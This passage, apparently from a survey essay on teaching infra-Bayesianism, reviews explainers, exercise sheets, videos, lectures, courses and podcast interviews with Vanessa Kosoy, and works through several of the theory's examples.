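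Matolcsi's example is a learner that has to predict a sequence of bits. The bit at position n is 1 if n is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, and 0 otherwise. All of the learner's hypotheses are finite-state machines, devices with a fixed number of internal states, and no such machine can produce this sequence for long. Matolcsi takes any policy that does well under all of these hypotheses and adds a clause telling it to guess the opposite of the next square-free bit as long as the bits so far match the sequence. Under each hypothesis the clause soon stops applying, so the altered policy still has low regret in every environment the learner considers. On the actual sequence, it guesses every bit wrong, and even after millions of examples it still misses every fourth bit, which is always 0.

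In his infra-Bayesian version, Murphy chooses the bits, and each hypothesis is a law that limits Murphy's choice. One law requires every fourth bit to be 0 and leaves the rest to Murphy. Murphy knows the learner's policy in advance and can make it wrong wherever the law allows, so even the best policy is only guaranteed to get a quarter of the bits right. A learner with low regret under this law must come close to that guarantee on every sequence Murphy could choose. The square-free sequence obeys the law, so the learner must get at least about a quarter of its bits right in the long run, even though none of the learner's hypotheses describes the sequence fully.

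The guarantee is modest, since someone tossing a coin would expect to get half the bits right as long as Murphy couldn't predict the coin. The learner doesn't have to find the pattern either. It could guess 1 every time, which is right at about 61 percent of positions, the proportion of whole numbers that are square-free, and wrong at every position divisible by four. Matolcsi was only "moderately satisfied" with this. Kosoy cares about overall success, not about which bits the agent gets right. A commenter under the post adds that an agent might have good reason to guess wrong at a position divisible by four, if that made other bits easier to guess.

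Wentworth had also asked for the theory's major results, and Matolcsi wrote that he didn't know of many. A commenter replied that the founders' article on infra-Bayesian physicalism does contain theorems. Matolcsi then distinguished results about a theory's own objects from results that answer a question people already had. He argued that complex analysis became widely studied because it could prove things like the prime number theorem, which interested people who didn't care about complex functions. He counted learning to take one box in Newcomb's problem as a result of the second kind. He worried that newcomers expected more such results than there were, and mentioned a group of young researchers who had asked him whether they could combine competing scientific theories into a single infra-Bayesian model.

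The commenter thought the boundary was blurrier, because if the aim is a mathematical theory of agents, a regret bound for a simple kind of agent is already a partial answer, and a strong enough bound would be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. Both positions are reasonable, but a beginner deciding whether to spend months on the theory needs to know which kind of result it offers. Of the explainers so far, only Matolcsi's covers this.

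In his account of Newcomb's problem, Matolcsi replaces the infinite reward of Nirvana with a rule that erases all the agent's losses for ever if Omega predicts wrongly. A reader asked why that was any less contrived. Diffractor and Vanessa had described both options in 2020. Infinite reward can represent any problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, but it makes the mathematics uglier. The second option, which gives the agent the best ordinary reward for ever, is more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Matolcsi felt that it came more naturally from the general framework with measures, which he had left out.

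### Gelb's sequence

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is much longer than any of these explainers. Its nine posts are five parts and separate proof sections for all but the first. It is also the only one known to have started as a commission. Gelb writes in the acknowledgements to the first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, that MIRI commissioned the work and that it then continued in CORAL, a research group that Kosoy leads. Kosoy commented on it and suggested mathematical examples, Appel discussed the third part with Gelb, and other people read drafts. There is no record of how Gelb first encountered the subject, but she clearly had more help from the founders than someone writing alone normally would.

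The first part uses coin flips and Omega's bets to explain why Bayesian guarantees fail, and requires little more than basic probability. The second part, published in May 2025, is entirely about ordinary reinforcement learning theory, background that shorter explainers had no room for. In it, Gelb defines in the classical setting nearly everything that she will later generalize.

Gelb's running example is a bird with three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Gelb works with losses to be minimized instead of rewards, so the bird has a loss of 1 when it gets no seeds and 0 when it does. If the bird tosses a coin to choose between the first two levers, the chance that it starts by stepping on lever 1 and getting nothing is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history in this way, and therefore an expected loss.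 To keep the total finite over an endless life, Gelb multiplies the loss at time t by (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is below 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the bird cares about the distant future.

She borrows a second example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to explain what it means for a set of environments to be learnable. In one environment, going left at the first step leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In the other, the directions are reversed. An agent that goes right with probability p has an expected loss of p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it expects to lose at least half of what is at stake. Caring more about the future doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first step. No policy does well in both environments, so the pair is not learnable. A regret bound is possible only for sets of environments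 without such traps.

The third part, from August 2025, replaces single distributions with credal sets. Gelb illustrates them with an urn of 100 red and black balls. An observer who knows nothing about the mix has a credal set containing every probability of drawing red from 0 to 1. If the observer learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to 1/4.

From there she generalizes the second part's definitions nearly one by one. An environment becomes a "crisp causal law", which takes a policy and returns a credal set over the agent's possible infinite histories. Expected loss becomes the highest expected loss in that set, and regret is the gap between this figure and the lowest that any policy could achieve under the same law. The part ends with a theorem that if any family of policies can learn a countable class of laws, so can an agent that gives every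 law in the class some prior probability and minimizes its prior-weighted worst-case loss. The second part contains the same theorem for Bayesian agents and ordinary environments, so the reader already knows its purpose.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets in its first four parts, a choice Gelb attributes to mathematical simplicity, so readers don't need signed measures, a-measures or the duality theorem. The theory still works because a policy is a complete plan for every possible history. An agent that picks its policy at the start and sticks to it never needs to update the credal set, so it avoids the problem that led Diffractor and Vanessa to introduce a-measures. Regret doesn't require an update either, because it compares losses over a whole life.

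Gelb's series is still not easy. It uses compactness to prove that a best policy exists, and discusses topologies on policies, histories and sets of distributions. Readers found several mistakes in the second and third parts. In the second, the probabilities that one formula gave to histories did not sum to 1, and Gelb had named the wrong norm as the source of a distance between distributions. Both norms give the same notion of convergence, so the proof that relied on it still works. The third part described the set of deterministic policies as a subset of a larger space, when it should have been a quotient that treats policies that always behave the same way as one. These mistakes are small, but finding them takes someone who checks each definition, and the older explainers attracted fewer such readers.

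One reader of the third part asked why an agent that refuses to put probabilities on the environments inside a law still puts a prior on the laws. The reply was that a prior over laws is the direct analogue of standard practice in reinforcement learning, and that the founders' group mostly proves bounds that hold for every law in a class and need no prior. The truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses, but some law among them probably describes it coarsely and correctly. Complicated laws take longer to learn, and a prior gives less weight to regret under them. This defends the prior as a way of grading the learner's performance, but it doesn't show that the agent has evidence for those particular probabilities, which may be what the reader wanted to know.

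In *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth part, Gelb moves to problems that a computer could solve. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Her version gives a credal set for the next state instead of a single distribution, and she introduces it with a toy problem about conserving Sumatran tigers. To see how such sets arise, suppose, with invented numbers, that a population counts as healthy if it has at least 40 tigers, and that the chance of falling below 40 within a year is 0.3 for a population just above the line and 0.1 for a large one. A model that records only "healthy" or "threatened" leaves out the exact number of tigers, so it can only give a range for this chance, from 0.1 to 0.3. An agent that plans for 0.3 has a guarantee that also holds for the detailed process. Gelb gives an algorithm for finding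 the best policy over a fixed number of steps and summarizes the known regret bounds.

She goes beyond credal sets only in the fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. It introduces "contributions", measures whose total weight may be less than 1. Since the agent is minimizing loss, any missing weight counts as zero loss. If Omega predicts wrongly, the model can give that outcome zero weight. Murphy wants the agent to lose as much as possible and so avoids such outcomes, which has the same effect as Nirvana without an infinite reward. This answers the question under Matolcsi's post better than any of the replies there. The agent meets each puzzle repeatedly and has to learn how to act. Besides three versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, Gelb covers XOR blackmail, in which a predictor writes to demand money only if exactly one of these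 is true: the recipient's house has termites, or the recipient will pay.

Readers who finish all five parts can follow a definition of infra-Bayesian regret, solve small decision processes and explain how the theory handles predictors. They will not learn the 2020 update rule for a-measures, the duality between sets and functionals, or infra-Bayesian physicalism. The sequence summarizes regret bounds but does not teach readers to prove new ones. Readers of the older posts also have to translate, since the founders used to call credal sets "crisp infradistributions" and causal laws "belief functions", and wrote about rewards where Gelb writes about losses.

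Some readers will need to go back to the 2020 sequence. Diffractor and Vanessa added a note to it that calls their notation obsolete and directs newcomers to Gelb, but they also said that the sequence contains some results not covered anywhere else, so a researcher may still depend on it. A commenter under the opening post once recommended including it in any curriculum because it served as a table of contents for everything else. Beginners no longer need it for that purpose.

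### One urn, three versions of the worst-case rule

Larsen, Matolcsi and Gelb all explain the worst-case rule. Gelb's example of an urn with 100 balls, at most 25 of them red, shows how much a reader can calculate with each version. Suppose an agent must guess a ball's colour and a right guess is worth 1.

Larsen writes the rule as a formula over a given set of environments. If at most a quarter of the balls are red, guessing black is worth between 0.75 and 1, depending on the mix, and guessing red is worth between 0 and 0.25. The worst cases are 0.75 and 0, so the agent guesses black. The reader can apply the formula to any problem small enough to fit in a table, as long as the set of environments is given. The formula doesn't show how an agent would learn that at most a quarter of the balls are red.

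Matolcsi gives no formula, but his Murphy plays many rounds and the agent doesn't know the law at first. In each round, Murphy picks the probability of red, which the law caps at one quarter. An agent that knew this would guess black every time and be right in at least three-quarters of the rounds, on average. So a learner with low regret under the law must end up close to that figure or above it, however Murphy varies the probability. A reader can derive such long-run guarantees for simple laws using only arithmetic, but can't work out how long the learning takes or whether any learner has low regret under every law in a given class.

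Gelb's version turns rewards into losses, so guessing black has a worst-case loss of 0.25 and guessing red has a worst-case loss of 1. The regret of guessing red under this law is the difference, 0.75. Because she defines regret for every policy and every law, a reader can average these regrets over a prior and check whether the average shrinks as γ approaches 1, which makes precise what it would mean for an agent to learn the urn.

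None of the three versions covers an agent that stops after seeing some of the balls and wants to recompute its best plan from there. The reader needs the pairs (m, b) in adamShimi's guide for that, where b represents the reward the agent would have received if the draws had come out differently.

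## Teaching by exercises, videos and recorded lectures

Careful reading had not made Abram Demski fluent in the theory, and Appel thought reading alone would not be enough. Anyone who wants to prove things about inframeasures, or use them casually as a tool on other problems, needs practice, and the posts had no exercises. So Appel wrote a set of problem sheets that lead readers to invent much of the basic theory for themselves. Appel modelled them on a series of exercises on fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher.

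Appel argued that people learn faster and remember more by working through problems and proofs than by slogging through the old posts. But the sheets contain little motivation or philosophy. Appel compared them to a functional analysis textbook, which assumes the reader already wants to learn the subject.

### A problem from the first sheet

The sheet that Diffractor and colleagues published in September 2022 works towards what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. This is the duality between sets of a-measures and concave functionals, and so the reason infradistributions have two definitions. It starts much lower down. In Problem 1, a function f is affine if it respects mixtures, so that for any p between 0 and 1,

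f(px + (1 − p)y) = p f(x) + (1 − p) f(y).

The reader has to show that f is a linear function plus a constant. The constant must be f(0), so let g(x) = f(x) − f(0). The equation above still holds after subtracting a constant, so g respects mixtures too, and g(0) = 0. The reader then has to show that g is linear, meaning g(cx) = c g(x) for every number c and g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).

1. Mix x with 0. Since g(0) = 0, the equation becomes g(px) = p g(x), which settles multiples between 0 and 1.
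2. If c is greater than 1, then 1/c lies between 0 and 1. Applying step 1 to the point cx gives g(x) = (1/c) g(cx), so g(cx) = c g(x).
3. Mix x and y equally. This gives g(½(x + y)) = ½ g(x) + ½ g(y). By step 1 the left side is ½ g(x + y), so g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
4. Set y = −x in step 3. Then g(x) + g(−x) = g(0) = 0, so g(−x) = −g(x), which covers negative multiples.

A reader posted much the same argument in the comments, but used f instead of g in step 3 and concluded that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). That fails whenever f(0) isn't zero. If f(x) = 2x + 3, for example, f(3) is 9 but f(1) + f(2) is 12. The reader also left out negative multiples. Nobody replied to point out either problem. The reader was not a beginner, and went on to attempt a proof of the separating hyperplane theorem, which says that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it.

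Another commenter had worried that people with no background in mathematics might get hopelessly stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't, and said the sheet should direct them to a guide on writing proofs. Such a guide would help, but someone else usually has to catch a slip like the one in Problem 1.

In Problem 2, readers show that a concave function on a line is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of all the affine functions that lie above it. Problem 3 adds the conditions that the function never decreases, never changes faster than its input, and is at least 0 at 0. The affine functions above it must then have slopes between 0 and 1 and be at least 0 at 0.

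These lines are a-measures for a world with only one possible outcome. In such a world, a reward function is a single number x, and a pair (m, b) gives it the value mx + b, a line with slope m. For a set with the two pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), a reward of 0.2 is worth 0.2, the smaller of 0.2 and 0.35, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.75, the smaller of 1 and 0.75. The graph of these values bends downwards at x = 0.5, so it is concave. Problem 2 goes in the opposite direction, from the bent graph to the lines.

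The later problems replace the number x with a reward function over many outcomes, and the slope with a measure. By the end, readers have shown that a functional meeting the conditions always takes the lowest value over some set of a-measures. The person who had posted solutions wrote, "Oh hey, worst case selection!" Larsen and Matolcsi start from the worst-case rule and ask readers to accept it. Readers who do the exercises derive it from a few conditions on how an agent values rewards, which better explains why anyone would plan for the worst.

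### Testing the sheets

Before the first sheet came out, Appel described being stuck. The exercises weren't calibrated for difficulty, and feedback was sparse because someone had to work through all of them to give useful feedback. Meanwhile, Appel kept sending people private links. Appel thought it might be best to release the sheets one at a time and have a group work through each, as people had done with the fixed-point exercises.

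Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen eventually did the work as part of a project with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), adding definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Several other people tested the problems, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova. After the sheet was published, readers found more errors, including a vector space definition that was missing a condition. One commenter objected that mathematicians usually let p be any real number when they define "affine". Problem 1 resolves this, since a linear function plus a constant satisfies the equation for every real p. Another reader posted a complete set of solutions on a blog and asked people to look for mistakes.

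Diffractor and colleagues said that more sheets were on the way, and that Appel would publish the unpolished versions if nobody polished them. Part 2 doesn't seem to have appeared in either form, most likely because each sheet needed as much work as the first and the project that paid for the first was over. Part 1 stops well short of the theory's uses, and Diffractor and colleagues admitted that it was a bit distant from much of the later work. Without the later sheets, a reader who finishes it still has to learn from the posts how an agent updates or acts.

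People still use the sheet, though. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, a post from December 2025, describes a five-week research programme that 298 people signed up for and about 15 took part in. The programme began two weeks late, partly because the study guides for its tracks were far harder to write than the organizer had expected, since each writer first had to read a lot and learn the underlying mathematics. Next time, the organizer plans to start with a reading list and links to existing material, including *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*.

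### What the beginner videos cost

Parker and Garrod also made the beginner video series *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* during their summer fellowship under Appel. The exercise sheet's link to the series didn't work at first because the videos weren't finished. The videos assume no prior knowledge and explain at a high level what the theory is and how it is supposed to help with alignment. They are also for people who want to master the technical details and use them in their own alignment research, and prepare viewers for the 2020 sequence.

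Parker and Garrod spent about 320 hours making the videos, on top of their 400 hours of combined study. If they shared the work equally, each spent 360 hours, or nine full-time weeks. More than half of that time was study, with one of the theory's two founders available to answer their questions. Some of the hours probably went into the exercises, since the two projects overlapped.

Anyone planning similar material should therefore first find out whether the people making it already know the subject. If they do, 320 hours is a reasonable guess for a series of this kind. Newcomers should expect to spend longer learning than filming, and a three-month fellowship will leave them little time for anything else, though their study also produces more people who understand the theory.

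Whether the videos were worth the effort depends on how many people learned from them. If they saved a serious student 50 of the 200 hours that Parker and Garrod each spent on study, fifteen such students would make up for the full 720 hours. Fifteen is a small audience for an introduction to most subjects, but it may not be for this one. The announcement received 140 points and six comments on LessWrong, and Kosoy's lectures later received 78 points. These scores suggest that forum readers were glad the videos existed, but people can vote for a video series without watching it.

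Videos are also harder to update than text when a theory is still changing, because correcting an old definition means recording the passage again instead of spending a few minutes on an edit.

### Kosoy's reading list and lectures

Kosoy's own teaching materials cover the whole learning-theoretic agenda, not just infra-Bayesianism. For some time she privately sent a standard reading list to people who asked. She held back from publishing it out of a sort of perfectionism, because many of the entries might not be the best sources on their topics and she hadn't read all of them in full. As requests grew more frequent, she decided that an imperfect list was better than none. She published it in 2023 as the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* and invited readers to suggest better sources.

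The reading list has about fifteen books, followed by papers on reinforcement learning theory. The books cover subjects including computational complexity, lambda calculus, probability, game theory and category theory. For most of them, Kosoy picks out the chapters that matter, such as chapter 17 of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook and chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas's book on information theory. The selection from Kreyszig's book on functional analysis includes the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the separating hyperplane theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and which readers need in order to prove the duality theorem in full.

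Someone interested only in infra-Bayesianism could probably skip the lambda calculus, but the list doesn't mark which books belong to which part of the agenda. It also has no exercises of its own, so a person working alone has to choose problems from the textbooks. Kosoy was puzzled when forum users nominated the list for LessWrong's annual review of the best posts, since it was only meant for self-study. She has kept it more or less up to date and uses it with the scholars she mentors.

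Kosoy gave a series of recorded lectures on the agenda to the Winter 2024 cohort of those scholars at the MATS fellowship. William Brewer helped with the recording, Kosoy's spouse Marcus Ogren edited the videos, and she released them in October 2024 to go with the reading list. These videos took much less work to produce than Parker and Garrod's, because Kosoy already knew the material and was going to teach it anyway, so the extra work was in the recording and editing. Kosoy apologized for the bad sound and said she would try to do better next time.

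The lectures leave out two notable topics, metacognitive agents (roughly, agents that reason about their own thinking) and infra-Bayesian physicalism. An older recorded talk covers metacognitive agents. Gelb's sequence doesn't teach physicalism either, so a newcomer who reaches that topic still depends on the founders' posts and Kosoy's second interview with Filan. Kosoy said she might record more lectures to fill out the playlist.

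### Courses in 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025, Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for about two years, taught an online course that he organized with Alex Flint. The course grew out of a set of problems Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop the previous summer. He and Flint wanted to teach people enough to solve them, starting with classical learning theory and leading to infra-Bayesianism. That would take a long time, so they ran a six-week trial on the early topics, such as Markov decision processes and how much data a learner needs.

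Each week had an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of homework. Students needed the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major, but not knowledge of any particular advanced subject. Applicants had to submit solutions to two problems, one meant to be fairly straightforward and the other hard. Szucs and Flint used the answers to choose a group of similar ability and to set the level of the course. Appel had no such information about the people who would use the infra-exercises.

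The organizers also tried to keep people from dropping out. The course cost $200, but a grant refunded students $25 for each week they attended and $50 for finishing, so anyone who completed it paid nothing. The organizers received what they called a very promising number of applications. But the entry problems put some people off. One person asked which textbooks would take someone from high-school mathematics to understanding the questions, and another guessed that their own level was too low for the course.

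In October 2025 Kosoy posted the recordings, with homework and notes, as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*. They are for people who want to work on her research agenda but need to learn the background first. According to a comment on the post, the organizers had no plans for another round. People can still watch the lectures and do the homework, but without the weekly discussion, where someone might notice a mistake like the one in the solution to Problem 1. The part of the course that would have reached infra-Bayesianism hasn't been taught.

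The Iliad Intensive gave mathematicians another way to move into alignment in 2026. It is a month-long, in-person course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and it runs every second month. About 20 people helped develop the materials for the April 2026 cohort, and the organizers then released them with exercises and solutions. In one module, students prove the classical result that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true environment. The outlines of the modules on agency include logical induction and updateless decision theory, but not infra-Bayesianism.

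## Explaining the theory in a podcast interview

An interview takes less effort to follow than a course or a problem sheet, and it can reach people who would never start either. Filan interviewed Vanessa Kosoy twice for AXRP, in March 2021 about the basic theory and in April 2022 about infra-Bayesian physicalism. In the 2021 episode, he hoped to give listeners "something of an overview". He told anyone who wanted the mathematics to read the posts, which Diffractor and Kosoy no longer recommend to beginners.

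### Describing a set of distributions aloud

Filan asked why the theory couldn't use the normal probability theory "that many listeners know and love". Kosoy introduced convex sets of probability distributions. Filan then asked what the set added, since a Bayesian could average over all of it and would do well if the truth lay inside it and badly if it didn't. Kosoy answered with the example of a string of bits whose even-numbered bits are all 0.

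In the spoken version, Kosoy swaps the even and odd bits. She starts with a hypothesis that the even bits are 0, then describes the set of distributions that make the odd bits 0 and leave the even ones free. Filan's next question has the even bits as 0, and a later one has the odd bits as 0. Someone reading the transcript can quickly sort this out, but a listener has to notice the swap while following the argument. In a passage on games, Kosoy also says "realizable" when she means "rationalizable", a term from game theory, and corrects herself after Filan's next question.

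Filan asked the question about averaging again in 2022, this time suggesting an example himself. Suppose a Bayesian treats the odd bits as independent fair coin flips, but only a third of them are 1s in the long run. Fair flips produce 1s half the time in the long run with probability 1, so the Bayesian has assigned probability 0 to what actually happens. A credal set that places no constraints on the odd bits includes this case, and Kosoy agreed that it was a good example.

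The 2021 interview becomes too technical when Filan asks how these sets relate to the objects in the posts, the sa-measures and "closed convex cones, which people can look up". A listener who had studied humanities followed easily for about 20 minutes, then paused at 28:19 to look them up. The explanations online required linear algebra, and the listener had only high-school calculus. Someone explained convex sets and cones in the comments. Filan wrote that it was fine to carry on without knowing what they were, and that perhaps he should have said so out loud. Shortly after the point where the listener had paused, Kosoy told Filan that the cones were "just a technical thing".

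### What Filan's questions added to the posts

Filan asked about a connection Kosoy had mentioned between infra-Bayesianism and logic, because he hadn't noticed it in the posts. She and Appel had barely written about it yet. If two credal sets represent two properties of the world, she uses the distributions that belong to both sets to represent "both hold", and the smallest convex set containing both sets to represent "at least one holds".

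This differs from ordinary logic. Suppose A puts the chance of rain at exactly 0.5, B puts it at 0 and C puts it at 1. "B or C" has to include every mixture of the two, so it covers all chances from 0 to 1, and "A and (B or C)" leaves 0.5. But A has no value in common with B or with C, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is empty. In ordinary logic, the two expressions would mean the same thing.

Empty sets also help explain the Nirvana trick, which Filan thought seemed like "kind of a hack". Kosoy said she had introduced the infinite reward ad hoc, but that she and Appel had then found a better way to describe it. A hypothesis can assign an empty set of distributions to an event, which means the event is impossible. The agent values each event by its worst case. Adding a distribution to a set can only lower the minimum, so the minimum over an empty set is infinite. Promising infinite reward if Omega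 predicts wrongly is therefore equivalent to saying that Omega can't predict wrongly.

The discussion of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder to follow by ear. The Nirvana trick fails there, and Kosoy suggested fixing it by making the agent's actions slightly random, as learning algorithms often do anyway. Filan couldn't see how this would help, since Omega could still leave the box empty and never have its prediction tested. Kosoy explained only on her third attempt that the coin that sometimes changes the agent's action also affects whether the box is full. The agent then sometimes sees a full box even if Omega expected it to take both, and can prove Omega wrong. Readers with the same doubt about a written explanation would have had to resolve it themselves.

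Near the end, Filan asked whether people who convert to infra-Bayesianism "as a mid-life crisis" should calculate the worst case from the day they were born or from the day they converted. Kosoy hadn't thought about this, but her first guess was that they should act as though they had been infra-Bayesian since birth and had for some reason behaved differently. This reminded her of a property of the update rule they hadn't yet discussed. How an agent should update on an event depends on what it would have done if the event had not happened.

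She didn't give an example, but the coin game from the 2020 sequence provides one. An agent that plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails should also say "tails" if it lands heads. If it had instead planned to say "heads" on tails, it would earn nothing on the tails branch in COPY, so b would be 0 instead of 0.5, while in REVERSE HEADS b would still be 0.25. When the coin lands heads, saying "heads" would then be worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" would be worth 0 in COPY, so "heads" would be the better answer. The agent's best response to seeing heads therefore depends on what it planned to do if the coin landed tails, even though that didn't happen. Filan called it "a spooky update rule", and a listener would have trouble working this out from Kosoy's description.

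### An invitation, a towel and a red room

Before the 2022 interview, Filan asked people what they wanted to hear about. Many seemed to be putting off reading the infra-Bayesianism posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. In a part of the episode called "An invitation to infra-Bayes", he asked Kosoy to "toot your own horn a little bit" and tempt these people to read them. She replied that many questions about AI run into non-realizability, including how to deal with predictors, how agents can model one another, and how an agent can modify itself or build a smarter one. This is a good argument for people who already work on such questions. Others might still wonder what they could do after reading the posts, since she didn't mention a specific result they would learn.

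Filan then listed five problems associated with agents that are part of the world they reason about, and asked whether physicalism would help with each. Kosoy said physicalism would help an agent model a world that includes itself. For uncertainty about mathematical facts, self-improvement, and asking what would happen if a program gave a different output, she thought the earlier theory already provided most of what was needed, especially if the agent could also run experiments on a computer. She had no good solution yet for games between programs that can read each other's source code, but didn't expect to need physicalism for one. So a newcomer interested in one of the last four problems could leave the hardest material until later.

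To show why physicalism is needed, she imagined someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then some constant of nature changes. This exception is very short to state in terms of pixels, so an AI that prefers simple descriptions of its own observations will take it seriously. In terms of physics it is very contrived, because one camera has no special role in physical law. Physicalist hypotheses avoid this problem by describing the universe from outside, but the agent then has to work out where it is in that universe.

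Her example for this step was a red room. The agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see the room, so it compares the case where its program responds to the red room by lifting the left hand with the case where it responds by lifting the right. If the hypothesis implies that the physical universe would look different in the two cases, then the universe is running the program with the red room as input, and the agent should expect to see the room. Otherwise, the agent can't conclude that the program is running on that input.

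This is easy enough to follow without symbols, but the mathematical version, which Kosoy calls the bridge transform, is not. It turns a belief about Φ × Γ into one about Φ × 2^Γ × Γ, where Φ is the set of ways the physical universe could be and Γ is the set of ways all programs could turn out. 2^Γ contains every subset of Γ and represents what the physical universe reveals about the programs' outputs. The transcript has explanations of some of these symbols in square brackets, but they don't help people who are only listening. Filan himself had to ask what Φ was after Kosoy introduced it.

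Filan asked Kosoy about the "monotonicity principle", which she called the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. Under this principle, running more programs can only make an agent happier. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy person living a fun life and the other a person who wishes they didn't exist, and suggested that the agent must want either both or neither to run. Kosoy replied that the agent can't want any program not to run. It can never be sure that a program isn't running at some finer level of detail, so in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. She admitted that she and Appel didn't understand this constraint well. She also said they hadn't proved any loss bounds in the article, although she thought the ideas would yield some very simple ones.

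### What listeners took from it

On LessWrong, the 2021 interview has 35 points and 12 comments, compared with 111 points and 62 comments for the opening post of the 2020 sequence. But in the discussion of Abram Demski's job advertisement, one reader thought the interview was the first thing on the subject they "didn't bounce off", and planned to see whether the transcript could be condensed further. Another reader had found one paragraph especially enlightening and copied it into their own post.

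Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark about "dogmatic belief" in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, but doesn't say whether she discovered the theory through the interview. No contributor is known to have named either episode as their introduction to the theory.

The best evidence of what people understood comes from an online event in March 2021, which LessWrong users announced as *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2021). They set aside 30 minutes for listening to the podcast episode or reading its transcript, and 90 for discussion. The episode is over an hour long, so listeners could not finish it in 30 minutes even at double speed. Participants then posted their questions, and the theory's authors answered many of them.

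Several participants had learned the vocabulary but not the reasons behind it. One had found the bits and the Nirvana trick helpful, but didn't get "the whole convex set thing", what sa-measures were, or why an update should include reward from events that didn't happen. Another had found the eight posts of mathematics scary and hadn't read them. Someone else asked whether the theory made sense without Murphy. One reply started from the idea that a probability is the limit of a frequency over many trials. If the frequency never settles, one can use the range over which it keeps moving. In Gelb's example of coin flips in runs that double in length, that range would run from one-third to two-thirds.

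Even the example with the bits caused disagreement. A participant thought that a Bayesian with the Solomonoff prior, which includes every computer program as a hypothesis and gives more weight to short ones, would learn the even bits. But if the odd bits follow no rule, any program that reproduces them exactly has to store the ones seen so far as a list. After the list runs out, one such program keeps outputting zeros for the even bits, and another switches to ones. The second program is hardly longer than the first, because it can use the end of the list as the signal to switch, so the prior doesn't strongly favour the zeros continuing. The participant eventually accepted this, but someone else replied that the Solomonoff prior could probably handle this case and would fail only on more general patterns. The example is easy to picture, but it may not clearly illustrate the failure it is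 meant to show.

The same participant didn't know how an infra-Bayesian agent could learn from observation that Omega predicts its actions. Filan said that he hadn't understood the learning theory when he recorded the interview and was "too afraid to ask". Another reply explained that one can write such a predictor into a hypothesis, but that more work was needed on which kinds of predictor an agent can learn about. Listeners couldn't have learned this from the interview, and an interviewer who knew the subject better might have asked about it.

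Two participants said they planned to read the posts in detail, and the one who had asked about the Solomonoff prior also meant to go back to them. Someone else had been invited to MIRIxDiscord, the founders' chat server, apparently in connection with the event, and asked Appel to check for a private message. Two later comments repeated the request. The interview gave these people a reason to go further, but it is not clear how far any of them got.

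### An interview about why theory matters

Will Petillo later interviewed Kosoy on video, probably in late 2023 or early 2024, and published a transcript. He wanted a relatively beginner-friendly account of her research agenda and of why AI safety needs more theory. Kosoy discusses infra-Bayesianism only briefly, as a way for agents to reason about worlds too complicated to simulate. She describes Newcomb's problem and says her theory leads to the right choice, but doesn't mention sets of distributions or the worst-case rule. She also explains that she came to the theory through uncertainty about mathematical facts, and only later saw non-realizability as the more general reason for it.

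Petillo asked why researchers shouldn't just study existing AI systems and revise their theories as data come in. Kosoy answered that a trend can break down without warning, and that by the time anyone notices, it may be too late. She compared the situation with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide causes warming. Without that theory, people would have only a correlation and could argue endlessly about its cause. She also thought AI was probably still decades from becoming an existential risk, whereas others at MIRI had turned to policy because they expected too little time to develop a theory. A viewer who agrees with their shorter timeline has less reason to start learning infra-Bayesianism.

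When Petillo asked how to get involved, Kosoy recommended her summary of the agenda and her reading list. It was already too late to apply for her track at the MATS fellowship, and the war in Israel had forced her to postpone an internship programme there. Even a convinced viewer would have had to start by reading alone. The interviews could help viewers decide whether to start, and make terms like "non-realizability" less intimidating. But Kosoy doesn't work through a full proof or give the audience a problem to solve in any of them, so they offer no practice in the mathematics a contributor needs.

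## Running a mentored fellowship

In the winter of 2022, Vanessa Kosoy started offering people who wanted to prove new results a problem to work on and an expert to check their work. Earlier that year, she had tried to hire a mathematician who needed neither. She was also running a prize for people who could work on their own.

### A job and a prize for people who could work alone

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) was a new charity in Israel, directed by David Manheim, with Kosoy on its board. In April 2022, ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* advertised one full-time research job with Kosoy, which could be done remotely from most parts of the world. A grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme paid for the position. The salary was between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, a range Kosoy took from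 academic pay in the United States.

Candidates needed a record of mathematical research that included non-trivial original theorems. Most would have a PhD in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, though ALTER didn't require one. The researcher could choose from ten open problems, at least four of them about infra-Bayesianism, or propose another that Kosoy thought important enough. They would have to get results with "minimal or no guidance".

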